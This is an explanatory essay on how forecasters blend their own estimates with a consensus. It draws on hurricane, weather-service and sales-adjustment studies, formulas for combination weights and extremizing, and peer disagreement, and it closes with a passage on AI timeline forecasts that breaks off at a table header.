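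Blending is still the safer choice, because a model that looks best over one season has probably had some luck. The National Hurricane Center says its official forecast is usually about as accurate as the year's best model, and attributes this to its forecasters' reliance on consensus rather than to picking the best model in advance. DeepMind's model has now led for two seasons, which is better evidence than most yearly leaders have had, but it can still do badly on a given storm. Brennan said that it did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific, and that the Center's forecasts of Isaias's strength were 20–40% more accurate than DeepMind's.

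An AI model's forecast is harder to check than a physics model's. A specialist can look at a physics model's troughs and winds and see why it turns a storm. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Lowry said of the AI models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," and added that the same goes for their failures. Without that check, the forecaster has to rely more on the AI model's past errors.

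### What steady forecasts are worth to users

Cangialosi and colleagues argue that users can plan around a stable forecast, which is a reason for consistency separate from accuracy. During Dennis, an emergency agency that sent its crews and supplies wherever the latest guidance pointed would have started in the Florida panhandle, switched to New Orleans, and switched back within a day. An agency that followed the official track would have made one small adjustment.

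Reversing a forecast does harm, and each reversal may make people slower to respond to the next warning. Responding late to a real shift also does harm. The Center issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds are expected and warnings about 36 hours before. A one-day lag in the forecast track does little harm five days before the storm arrives, but two days before, it can use up most of the time a town has to evacuate.

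Users can also wait for the next forecast. Suppose a county can evacuate tonight for $10 million and would lose $50 million if a hurricane hit it unprepared. The forecast gives a 30% chance of a hit, so doing nothing costs $15 million on average. If tonight were the only chance to act, the county should evacuate. But suppose tomorrow's forecast will be either 60% or 0%, with equal chances. A rushed evacuation tomorrow would cost $15 million, and the county would need it only half the time, so waiting costs $7.5 million on average and is the best choice. If the rushed evacuation would cost $25 million instead, waiting would cost $12.5 million on average, and the county should evacuate tonight.

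The county can make this calculation only if tomorrow's forecast will move as far as the evidence does. If the true probability rises from 30% to 60% but the forecasters publish only a quarter of the change, the county sees a forecast of 37.5%. If its rushed evacuation costs $20 million, it should evacuate at any probability above 40%, so it stays even though the true probability is 60%. The Center applies continuity to a track, not a probability, but a track forecast that lags behind the evidence can mislead a town in the same way.

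Continuity helps users who would otherwise overreact to every change, but it can hurt those who know how to allow for noise. A ship's captain who can easily change course would prefer a forecast that shifts more between updates, provided it is more accurate. When the Center smooths its track, it does so for both groups.

### When belief and published forecast differ

A forecaster may therefore have good reason to publish something other than her best estimate. She can make the compromise explicit. Let B be her best estimate after she has allowed for noise, and let κ be the weight she puts on avoiding a change, compared with avoiding an error. The forecast that minimises

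(F − B)² + κ(F − F_before)²

is

F = (B + κF_before)/(1 + κ)

At κ = 0 she publishes B, and at κ = 1 she goes halfway from her last forecast to B.

Suppose her typical error would be 150 km if she moved all the way to B, which is 80 km west of her last track. If she goes halfway, she stops 40 km short of B and her typical error rises to √(150² + 40²), or 155 km. If B is 200 km away, going halfway leaves her 100 km short, and her typical error rises to 180 km. Stopping slightly short of B adds very little error, but the added error grows quickly with distance. Most revisions are small, which may be why the official track can be steadier than the plain average without being noticeably less accurate.

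The penalty on changes also means that the score is no longer proper. A forecaster scored this way does best by publishing something she doesn't believe, so she should record B separately. Otherwise she can't find out later whether her judgment was wrong or her caution was too great. A reader needs to know about the compromise as well. If the Center closes only a share a of the gap to an efficient consensus, the rest of the gap is still to come, and a reader who follows the official track should extrapolate it with

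λ = (1 − a)/a

This is the formula for a panel that is slow to absorb news. If a = 2/3, we should expect an official track that has just moved 50 km west to move another 25 km west. Looking directly at the model guidance is simpler when it is available.

Someone who forecasts only for her own use has no audience to reassure, and revising a forecast changes only her own opinion. She should therefore smooth her forecasts only as much as the noise justifies and set κ to zero.

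### An automated first guess

At the Center, the specialist makes this compromise by hand, in the same 50 minutes in which she weighs the models. Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues described an attempt to automate part of it in *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (2024). The Center has developed objective measures of consistency, and the team combines them with other inputs to turn model output into a draft forecast, much as a specialist would. The draft would also show her how large a change she is about to make. She would have more time to explain the hazards and talk to emergency managers, and the Center could more easily add longer-range forecasts.

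The summary they published doesn't include the formula or any test results. Any such system needs a setting like κ for how much error to accept to get a steadier track. Once the setting is explicit, the Center can rerun past seasons with different values and see how much each one reduces accuracy. It can also vary the setting by forecast range, smoothing five-day forecasts more than two-day ones.

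## How much weight one's own estimate should get

A forecaster who has no audience to reassure can ignore continuity, but she still has to choose w, the weight on her own estimate. In the opening case, the weight of 0.2 was arbitrary. It moved her forecast from the panel's 40% to 44%, given her own estimate of 60%.

### The weight that minimises the error

Bates and Granger (1969) derived the best weight in *The Combination of Forecasts*, using two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Granger (2001) recalled that a plain average of the two had beaten both, so the next step was to ask whether a weighted average would do better.

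Let σc be the typical error of the consensus, σm the typical error of her own estimate, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Assume that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. If she moves a share w of the way from the consensus to her own estimate, her error is

(1 − w) × the consensus's error + w × her own estimate's error

Squaring this and averaging over many forecasts gives

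(1 − w)²σc² + w²σm² + 2w(1 − w)ρσcσm

This is a U-shaped curve in w. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

w = (σc² − ρσcσm)/(σc² + σm² − 2ρσcσm)

Suppose the consensus is typically off by 10 points and she is typically off by 13.

| Error correlation ρ | Best w | Typical error at the best w | Typical error at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 7.93 | 8.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 8.97 | 9.31 |
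| 0.5 | 0.25 | 9.55 | 9.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 10.62 |
| 0.9 | −0.49 | 9.58 | 11.21 |

At ρ = 0.7 her own estimate is almost worthless, since even the best weight cuts the consensus's typical error by only 0.05 points. At ρ = 0.9 the best weight is negative, which would move her forecast from 40% to about 30%, away from her own estimate. This is because she makes the panel's mistakes in exaggerated form, so the gap between her estimate and the panel's shows which way the panel is wrong. She should still stay with the consensus, because the negative weight cuts the typical error from 10 points to 9.6 if ρ is 0.9 but raises it to 11.4 if ρ is really 0.7.

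Her estimate therefore earns weight only if

ρ < σc/σm

which here is 0.77. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the general version, and it is the same test that decides whether an older model run is worth averaging with a newer one.

The test is easier to understand if she splits each squared error into a part that both forecasts share and a part that belongs to only one. At ρ = 0.3 the shared part is 0.3 × 10 × 13 = 39. That leaves 61 of the consensus's 100 and 130 of her 169, so the best weight on her estimate is 61/(61 + 130) = 0.32. At the threshold, the shared part is the consensus's whole 100, so her estimate is the consensus plus extra errors of her own, and moving toward it only adds those errors.

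On yes/no questions, a forecaster should measure errors from the best probability anyone could have given, not from the outcome. If that probability is 40%, the outcome is typically 49 points away from it. Measured against outcomes, typical errors of 10 points for the consensus and 13 for her own estimate become 50.0 and 50.7, and a correlation of 0.3 between the errors becomes 0.96. Her estimate should still get a weight of 0.32, because the correlation above which it should get none also rises, from 0.77 to 0.99. A forecaster who compared 0.96 with 0.77 would wrongly ignore her own estimate.

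### Judging the correlation without a record

A forecaster with a record of past forecasts can find the best w without knowing σc, σm or ρ. It is the slope from regressing the consensus's error on the gap between her estimate and the consensus. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) notes that a regression whose weights must add up to one gives the same answer as Bates and Granger's formula. Weather services can use years of human changes to model guidance for this, but most other forecasters have to judge ρ directly.

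One way is to list the evidence behind the 60% and cross out whatever the panel already uses. Suppose the event is a new rail line opening by the end of 2030. She has four reasons for optimism: the operator's published schedule, a press report that the tunnels are finished, the record of similar projects, and her own visit to the depot, where most of the trains had already arrived. The panel has surely seen the first two and has probably considered the third, so only the depot visit stays on her list.

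She can then ask how far the depot alone should move someone who believes 40%. If she thinks projects that open on time are 1.2 times as likely to have trains this far along as projects that don't, the odds go from 40:60 to 48:60, a probability of 44%. That corresponds to a w of about 0.2.

The list can make her look more independent than she is. Two people who read different reports but extrapolate the same trend will both be wrong if the trend breaks, and neither would know in advance about a strike that stops construction in 2029. Wang and colleagues point out that forecasts usually come from similar methods and overlapping information, so their errors tend to be highly correlated. A forecaster who follows the same public news as the panel should probably start from a ρ of 0.6 or 0.7 and lower it only for evidence that remains on her list after the striking-out.

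### Updating for the news that moved the panel

Her estimate also has to be as recent as the panel's. Suppose she settled on 60% last quarter, when the panel was at 30%, and a very favourable report has since raised the panel's forecast to 65%. Combining her old 60% with the panel's new 65% at w = 0.2 gives 64%. She would then publish a lower figure than the panel, even though she was much more optimistic than it before the report.

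The report raised the panel's odds from 30:70 to 65:35, a factor of about 4.3. If she interprets it the same way, her own odds go from 60:40 to 260:40, or 87%, and her forecast becomes 69%. The mistake is smaller in the opening case. If news she hasn't yet considered caused the panel's whole rise from 30% to 40%, her updated estimate would be 70% and her forecast 46%, not 44%.

She should read the report and work out its effect before she looks at the panel's new figure. If she copies the panel's multiplier, she also copies any overreaction in it, which raises ρ. If her 60% already accounts for the report, she shouldn't update at all.

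### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

Economists have found for decades that a plain average of forecasts often beats a combination whose weights, such as w, are carefully estimated from past forecasts. Stock and Watson named this pattern the *forecast combination puzzle*. Wang and colleagues report that a plain average came third on yearly data in the M4 forecasting competition, against far more sophisticated methods.

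Most explanations start with the error in the estimated weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, its uncertainty adds

variance of the estimated w × variance of the gap between the two forecasts

to the expected squared error. With N past forecasts, this is roughly the best achievable squared error divided by N. At ρ = 0.3 the best weight has a squared error of 80.5, compared with 86.8 for going halfway and 100 for the consensus alone. The estimated weight therefore beats going halfway only after about 13 past forecasts. At ρ = 0.7 the best achievable figure is 99.1, so she would need more than 100 past forecasts before an estimated weight did better than ignoring her own view. Yes/no outcomes are so noisy that she would need about 130 even at ρ = 0.3.

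Estimation error may not fully explain why estimated weights often do no better than equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) also discusses structural breaks, after which weights learned in one period are wrong for the next. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that variability in the underlying models can swamp even large differences due to the weights. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), correcting for errors that persist from one period to the next made poorly performing estimated weights competitive on the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Some of the poor performance therefore seems to come from errors that no choice of weights removes.

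None of this means that she should set w = 0.5. The consensus is already an average, so if the panel has five members, equal weights give her one-sixth. Suppose that she and all five members are typically off by 13 points, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. The panel's average is then typically off by 10.1 points, her errors have a correlation of about 0.65 with the panel's, and the weight formula gives exactly 1/6. A good default for a panel of n members is therefore

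w = 1/(n + 1)

if she is about as accurate as they are and has no special evidence. In the opening case, she would publish 43% with a panel of five and 40.5% with a panel of 40.

Bates and Granger also suggested weighting forecasts by their past accuracy and ignoring correlations, which are hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues report that this has worked better than trying to allow for correlations. The method is risky for one person facing a panel, because it would give her estimate a weight of 0.37 whatever the correlation. At ρ = 0.7, the typical error of her combined forecast would be 10.3, worse than the panel's.

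### Pushing the consensus away from the base rate

A pooled probability can be too cautious even if every member is well calibrated. If five people each say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all five reasons could be much more confident than 60%. *Extremizing* means pushing the pooled probability further out to allow for this. The usual formula raises the odds to a power a:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

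With a = 2, 60% becomes 69%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give a second reason to extremize. If the right answer is 99%, errors can push estimates far below it but hardly above it, so the mean falls toward 50%. The median doesn't have this problem. When Baron and colleagues fitted the extremizing parameter *a* to 80 yes/no questions from a forecasting tournament, the median needed less extremizing than the mean but still benefited from it.

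| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best a | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Self-rated non-experts | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Self-rated non-experts | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

They fitted each a to the same questions they scored, so the reductions are somewhat overstated. Other studies found gains too. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), a one-parameter formula beat several common methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, recalibrated each person's forecast and then averaged the log-odds, which improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a plain average.

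The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is often the wrong reference point. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, push away from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any specific evidence. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast there is already four times the base rate. With a = 1.5, pushing away from 50% lowers that forecast to 35%. Applying the same power to the ratio of the forecast's odds to the base rate's odds raises the forecast to 62%.

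How far to push an average forecast toward 0% or 100% depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. For example, two experts estimate the chance that a lender's next borrower will default, and both start by treating every default rate as equally likely. Each looks at two past borrowers, sees two defaults and correctly says 75%. If they looked at four different borrowers, the right combined forecast is 83%. If one borrower was in both samples, it is 80%, and if both were, it is 75%, so the average needs no adjustment. The average can even be too extreme. If the second expert instead saw one of the same defaults and one repayment, she says 50% and the average is 62.5%, but the right forecast from the three borrowers is 60%.

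Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar reach the same conclusion with a more general model in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). Baron and colleagues also mention cases where the best *a* is below 1, presumably because the forecasters were overconfident.

The effect of extremizing, which pushes an estimate away from a starting probability, depends heavily on what that starting probability is. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay on advanced AI, argues that a reader who takes other people's views as seriously as her own might drop from about 20% to 10% or 7% through extremizing alone. That assumes a starting probability of 50%. If she thinks 5% is the right one, the push that lowered 20% to 10% would instead raise it to nearly 40%. People who forecast AI also read many of the same papers, which is a reason not to push far in either direction.

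Extremizing can also repeat a correction that the drift weight has already made. For the panel that moved from 10 to 15 months on a project that took 20, either doubling its distance from its starting point or setting λ = 1 gives 20 months, but doing one after the other gives 30. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) covers quantities like these, where extremizing pushes the forecast away from the average expected beforehand.

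When the forecaster and the panel hold different evidence, the best forecast may lie outside the range between their estimates. Suppose the base rate is 20%, the panel says 40%, she says 60%, and they share no evidence. The base rate gives odds of 1 to 4. The panel's evidence multiplies those odds by 2.67 and hers multiplies them by 6, so together they give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. No w between 0 and 1 gives 80%. If she strikes out almost nothing on her list, she should update the panel's figure directly with her evidence, as she did with the depot, and accept an answer above 60%.

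### When both sides have the same evidence

She may strike out everything and still disagree, because she reads the same evidence differently. Philosophers call this *peer disagreement*. Kelly (2006) counts people as epistemic peers on a question if they are equal in general intellectual virtues, such as honesty and thoroughness, and in exposure to the evidence and arguments.

On the *equal weight view*, she should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. Adam Elga defended this view in 2007, and David Christensen is sympathetic to it. If she is at 60% and one peer is at 40%, she would move to 50%. The weight formula gives the same result, because w = 0.5 whenever two forecasters are equally accurate, whatever the correlation. Elga argues that she should judge how reliable they both are without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise she could count every disagreement as a mistake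 by the peer and decide that she is the better forecaster without ever checking an outcome.

*Steadfast* views hold that a person can sometimes keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010), Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence actually supports. Suppose it supports 20%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They meet and split the difference at 80%. The equal weight view counts that as reasonable, although all they have learned is that someone else made a similar mistake. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, bases the answer on both the original evidence and the fact that other people read it differently.

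Steadfast advice is hard for a forecaster to apply because misreading the evidence feels the same as reading it correctly. Every member of the panel can be as confident in 40% as she is in her 60%. Unless her record shows that she reads evidence better than they do, the equal weight view is safer, which means w = 1/6 with a five-member panel. Kelly's objection does justify a larger weight when the forecaster can name the panel's mistake, such as two members taking "opening" to mean the first test runs. The panel can check a reason like that, but not her feeling that she has thought harder about the problem.

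The forecast a panel member submits need not match what she believes after weighing the consensus. Suppose members' own estimates now average 50%, but each member moves only a fifth of the way from last quarter's consensus of 30% toward her own estimate before answering. The panel publishes 34%, and the published forecast takes several more rounds to catch up with the new evidence. The consensus is more useful if members submit their own estimates and defer to one another only in their private beliefs.

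Members can also exaggerate, as contestants do when only the winner gets a prize. Wang and colleagues describe an analysis in which exaggeration makes the average more accurate, but anyone who acts on a single exaggerated forecast is worse off. The forecaster can avoid misleading either audience by publishing both her own estimate, 60%, and her forecast after taking the panel into account, 43%.

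## Whether human changes to model guidance improve forecasts

Weather forecasters and sales planners change computed forecasts every working day and soon learn the outcomes, so their records show how much weight people's own estimates deserve. Their changes have usually improved on a single model but seldom on a good consensus.

### When a change reduces the error

Suppose the guidance for tomorrow's high is 70°F and a forecaster raises it to 78°F. If the high is 75°F, she has cut the error from 5°F to 3°F. If the high is 73°F, she moved the forecast in the right direction but increased the error from 3°F to 5°F. Her change helps only if the guidance was more than 4°F too low, which is half the size of the change. A 2°F increase would help if the guidance was more than 1°F too low.

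Large changes do more damage than small ones when people make them for no good reason. If large changes help on average, the people who make them probably know something that the guidance doesn't include. But they may be picking easy cases, in which the guidance is so obviously wrong that a second model would have corrected it too. To test for this, we can compare the changed forecasts with the best guidance available, or look at difficult cases that somebody else selected.

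As with the own weight w, a regression on past cases shows how far her changes should have gone. Let β be the slope of the guidance's errors on her changes. Her changes lower the average squared error by

(2β − 1) × average squared change

so they help when β is above 0.5. If she had made every change half as large, the reduction would be

(β − 0.25) × average squared change

Halving beats the full change when β is below 0.75, and it beats leaving the guidance alone when β is above 0.25.

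### Temperature forecasters against averaged guidance

US weather forecasters have long started from model output statistics (MOS), equations that turn a model's output into a forecast for one place by using the model's past errors there. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics* (Baars and Mass, 2005) compared a year of official forecasts for 29 places with MOS from three models. A simple average of the three matched or beat the human forecasts at nearly every location. An average weighted by the models' past performance did better still.

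An earlier version of the study, Baars, Mass and Albright's *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, covers 30 stations from July to early November 2003 and averages four models. The table shows average temperature errors in °F.

| | Forecasters | Average of four MOS | MOS from the AVN model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 2.35 | 2.29 | 2.56 |
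| High, day 1 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.39 |
| Low, day 2 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| High, day 2 | 2.51 | 2.52 | 2.95 |
| Low, day 3 | 2.60 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| Days with a change of about 10°F or more | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.63 |

The forecasters were 0.21°F more accurate than the AVN, the best single model overall, but 0.06°F less accurate than the average. They clearly beat the average only on the first day's high, when they could still use fresh observations.

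The last row tests the forecasters on days chosen for their difficult weather. Their deficit grew to 0.16°F on those days, so their skill wasn't concentrated in difficult weather. The full-year study did find that they did best relative to MOS when temperatures were far from normal for the season. Both results can be true, because temperatures in a long heat wave are far from normal but change little from day to day.

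Baars and colleagues also plotted the average bias of both sets of forecasts over time. The two biases rose and fell together, and the forecasters' was slightly smaller. The forecasters were apparently starting from MOS and removing part of its bias. That is useful, but their errors remain highly correlated with the guidance's, so there is little to gain from a person's own estimate.

### Large changes at the Weather Prediction Center

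The Weather Prediction Center produces national rain and temperature forecasts for the US. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) reports that over two decades the center's forecasters beat the two main American models by 20–40% at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. Their margin over the European model was 5–15%. The American global model would have needed about 13 years to catch up at the rate it had been improving.

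The forecasters had newer information than the models did, which could explain some of their advantage. Novak and colleagues could rule that out for temperature, because the forecasters' preliminary forecasts of daily highs were 4–5% more accurate than a MOS forecast that came out four hours later.

The forecasters' gain over MOS also depended on how far they departed from it. Small changes, which they made most of the time, improved on it by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F improved on it by about 15% and were usually in the right direction. That is still a small gain for such large changes. Even if MOS was off by 10°F on average in those cases, a 15% improvement is only 1.5°F, so many of the changes must have overshot or gone the wrong way.

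The easy-case objection is serious here. The 15% is an improvement over statistics from a single model, but the forecasters could also see the European model and several ensembles. A forecaster who moved 9°F away from MOS may only have been moving toward the other guidance. If so, her skill was in recognising an outlier, and a plain average of the guidance would have made most of the same correction.

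Comparisons with better guidance support this reading. In 2012 the European ensemble mean, automatically corrected for bias and local detail, was significantly more accurate than the Center's forecasts of high temperatures five to seven days ahead. The forecasters had that ensemble about nine hours before their final deadline. For rain, an automated, corrected blend of models performed about as well as the forecasters, even for falls of three inches or more, and it came out about an hour earlier. Novak and colleagues conclude that it is premature to claim that human forecasts are superior, and they say more evidence is needed on large changes, measured against better guidance and in the most critical weather.

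### Forecasters against the National Blend

The National Blend of Models has since made a corrected consensus the normal starting point. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth compared its second version with the official forecasts from July to October 2016. At 1,319 weather stations, the two were about equally accurate for temperature. On a grid covering the country, the blend appeared better. That test favours the blend, because the grid comes from the same analysis that the developers use to correct it. The official forecasts did equally well in both tests.

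Systems that consistently forecast too little wind did well on average error but poorly on the Heidke score, which measures how often a forecast falls in the right category compared with chance. A forecaster trying to warn people about strong winds could therefore make a useful change that increases the average error.

Sims, Young and colleagues (2020) report in *National Blend of Models Update and Performance during High-Impact Events* that the blend performed comparably to other guidance, including the official forecasts, in extreme heat and cold, heavy rain, winter storms and high winds. They dispute the view, common among forecasters, that the blend is good mainly when the weather is quiet. Their evidence comes from case studies that people working on the blend chose, so it is weaker than a comparison over every extreme event.

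Forecasters may still be able to improve on the blend when only some of its inputs contain a major event. The National Weather Service's *NBM 5.0 Q&A Webinar Notes* acknowledge that blending mutes the signal in these cases, and that correcting for this would take many past cases of rare weather. A forecaster with good evidence that the minority of models is right can restore the signal. But the comparisons from 2016 and 2020 concern older versions of the blend, and version 5.0 went into operation on 5 May 2026, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026). Improving on the guidance has become harder for forecasters, as it has for hurricane specialists since an AI model began to beat their official track forecasts.

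Automation may also make forecasters worse at recognising when to depart from guidance. Novak and colleagues cite a warning by the meteorologist Lance Bosart that forecasters who rarely do so may lose this skill.

### Leaving out a model

A forecaster can drop the models she distrusts and average the rest, instead of changing the consensus directly. Hurricane forecasters call this a selective consensus. Suppose four models predict landfall 0, 20, 40 and 60 km east of a town, and a fifth predicts 400 km east. The average of all five is 104 km, and without the fifth it is 30 km.

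If the fifth model has a chance p of being right and the storm otherwise comes ashore at 30 km, the expected landfall is 30 + 370p km. Keeping all five models amounts to giving the fifth a 20% chance. Dropping it gives a lower expected squared error only if p is below 10%, where the expected landfall is halfway between the two averages. With n models that are initially equally likely to be right, the forecaster needs evidence beyond a model's being an outlier, strong enough to at least halve its chance, to justify dropping it.

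Forecasters had evidence for disregarding the American model during Hurricane Jeanne because the storm was poorly organised. In their slides, Zelinsky and Pasch compare this case with Tropical Storm Debby. On 23 June 2012 the models disagreed about Debby, and the consensus forecast for three days later was far from the storm's actual position. A selective consensus could have helped if the forecasters had known which models to drop. Zelinsky and Pasch warn that resolving such differences "is often more difficult than some may have you believe".

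Both storms are teaching examples, so they can't show how often a selective consensus works, but they do show what sort of reason to look for when leaving a model out. Novak and colleagues count removing a bad model among the most valuable decisions forecasters make at the Weather Prediction Center, and give the example of a model that has created a nonexistent tropical cyclone. A forecaster can check a satellite image to see whether the cyclone exists, but has no such check for a general feeling that a model has been doing badly.

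### Adjusted sales forecasts

Companies often use software to forecast the sales of each product and then have planners adjust the figures. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, smaller ones often reduced accuracy, and raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

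The working-paper version of *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gives a breakdown covering three manufacturers with monthly forecasts and one retailer with weekly ones. The table shows the median error as a percentage of actual sales for products whose forecasts planners adjusted.

| | Software's forecast | After adjustment | Repeating the last sales figure |
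|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 14.7% |

The manufacturers' planners beat both the software and the simplest possible forecast. The retailer's planners improved on the software when they lowered its forecasts, but repeating last week's sales would have been more accurate than either. Some of the retailer's apparent forecasting errors arose because its planners often wrote down how much to stock instead of how much they expected to sell. The software was also a weak benchmark, because its methods were well short of best practice and nobody had tuned them to the companies' data.

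Even for the manufacturers, raising forecasts increased the average error from 29.1% to 39.6% because a few of the increases were very bad, although the median error fell. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism. Planners at most of the companies named sales promotions as the main reason for their adjustments, and it is easy to expect too much from a promotion.

Larger changes were more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the typical amount, sales exceeded the software's forecast 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Larger cuts were in the right direction 79% of the time, compared with 63% for smaller ones. Planners seem to make large changes when their information is good and small ones when they are unsure, so a planner with a vague hunch wouldn't gain anything by making a larger change.

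Fildes and colleagues tested some remedies on held-out data. Cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments gave no reliable improvement, because the worst mistakes were large increases and many small cuts helped. Halving every adjustment made the increases more accurate. At the manufacturers, it lowered the median error from 21.7% to 18.1%, below the software's 21.0%. At the retailer, it lowered the error from 41.8% to 31.1%, still worse than the software's 26.1%. These results are roughly what one would expect if β was between 0.25 and 0.75 for the manufacturers' increases and below 0.25 for the retailer's.

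Halving the planners' cuts raised the average error at the manufacturers from 29.8% to 49.3%, nearly back to the software's 52.6%, because the large cuts had been correcting the software's worst errors. A company that shrinks every human change by the same fraction will lose much of the benefit of its best ones, so it should estimate β separately for increases and cuts.

### Update size among question forecasters

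Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps, while the least skilled tended to re-enter their first forecast or to make rare, large revisions. This seems to contradict the evidence from weather and sales.

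Participants were revising their own earlier forecasts and couldn't see anyone else's. Someone who says 60% when the crowd is at 40% can update in two-point steps and stay far from the crowd throughout. So the result is about how a forecaster should respond to news, and it doesn't limit how far she should depart from a consensus.

Small steps may also be more a result of accuracy than a cause of it. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made small updates owed their advantage to better first forecasts. Suppose the evidence supports 40%, and one person starts at 35% and another at 75%. The first needs to move five points and the second needs to move 35, so the second would do worse by copying the first person's small steps. Frequent updaters, by contrast, improved their forecasts over time, so updating often seems the safer habit to copy.

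A randomised experiment described in Scientific American adds some causal evidence. About half of the forecasters received an hour of training. They then updated in smaller, more frequent steps and were more accurate than the untrained group. However, the training may have helped partly by improving first forecasts, which would have made large revisions unnecessary.

### How often one person beats the consensus

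A forecaster can beat the consensus on many questions and still be less accurate overall. Suppose she is typically off by 13 points when the consensus is off by 10, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and both follow a bell curve. She will be closer to the truth on about 41% of questions, so she may remember plenty of successes. Over 50 independent questions, though, her average squared error will be lower than the consensus's only about 2% of the time.

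The few people who beat a consensus over a whole season may have been lucky. In a US college forecasting contest in the 1990s, a simple blend of statistical guidance from two models did better than 97% of the contestants. If hundreds of people enter such a contest, some will finish ahead of the blend without having more skill.

### Why quick feedback matters

The manufacturers' planners got results every month but learned little from them. After they made an adjustment in the wrong direction, their next adjustment was also in the wrong direction 33.0% of the time, about the same as the overall rate of 31.6%. Their software didn't make past errors easy to see, and they used its notes feature so little that they couldn't explain their own earlier changes to the researchers.

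By contrast, forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center had begun working from the best guidance, changing it only when they were confident, and getting faster feedback on their accuracy. Their lead over the European model in forecasting next-day rain nearly doubled in five years. Based on experience, Novak and colleagues attribute the gain to the first two practices, and they expect faster feedback to bring further gains, but they had no comparison group.

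Any forecaster can keep the same kind of record by writing down the consensus, her own forecast, her reason and, later, the outcome for each change. If about 75% of her changes are in the right direction, 16 independent changes are enough to distinguish her results from chance. At 60%, she needs about 100. She also needs the size of each change, because planners can often get the direction right and still overshoot badly.

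A forecaster's record should compare each change she makes with the best consensus available at the time. Otherwise she may credit herself with a correction that the average of several models already contained. If a question resolves in ten years, the record will have no result until then. In the meantime, people can check only the reason she wrote down, by asking whether the members of the consensus already knew it.

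## How forecasts of advanced AI have moved

Researchers call a forecast of advanced AI an AI timeline, meaning a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined capability. Most timelines cannot be scored for years, but forecasters revise them several times a year, so there are many revisions and almost no outcomes to check them against.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive come from sources such as a computer model, a forecasting site, an expert panel, a survey of researchers and many individual bloggers. No organisation publishes a single consensus timeline, and in 2026 these forecasts didn't all move in the same direction.

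### What each group forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and, since August 2026, Brendan Halstead each put their own parameters into the group's model, then adjust the result by judgment. Their main milestone is the automated coder, an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) clarified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause could delay the milestone by years without proving their forecasts wrong.

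Anyone can forecast on Metaculus at any time, and the community median gives more weight to recent forecasts. In its question on "weakly general AI", forecasters predict when one system will pass a set of tests that includes a Turing test, a school maths exam and an old Atari game. A harder question, on the first "general AI system", also requires the system to assemble a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) summarises the institute's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The panel's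 median estimate of the chance that it does is 80%, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

AI Impacts, another research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming science continues without major disruption.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median | Previous median |
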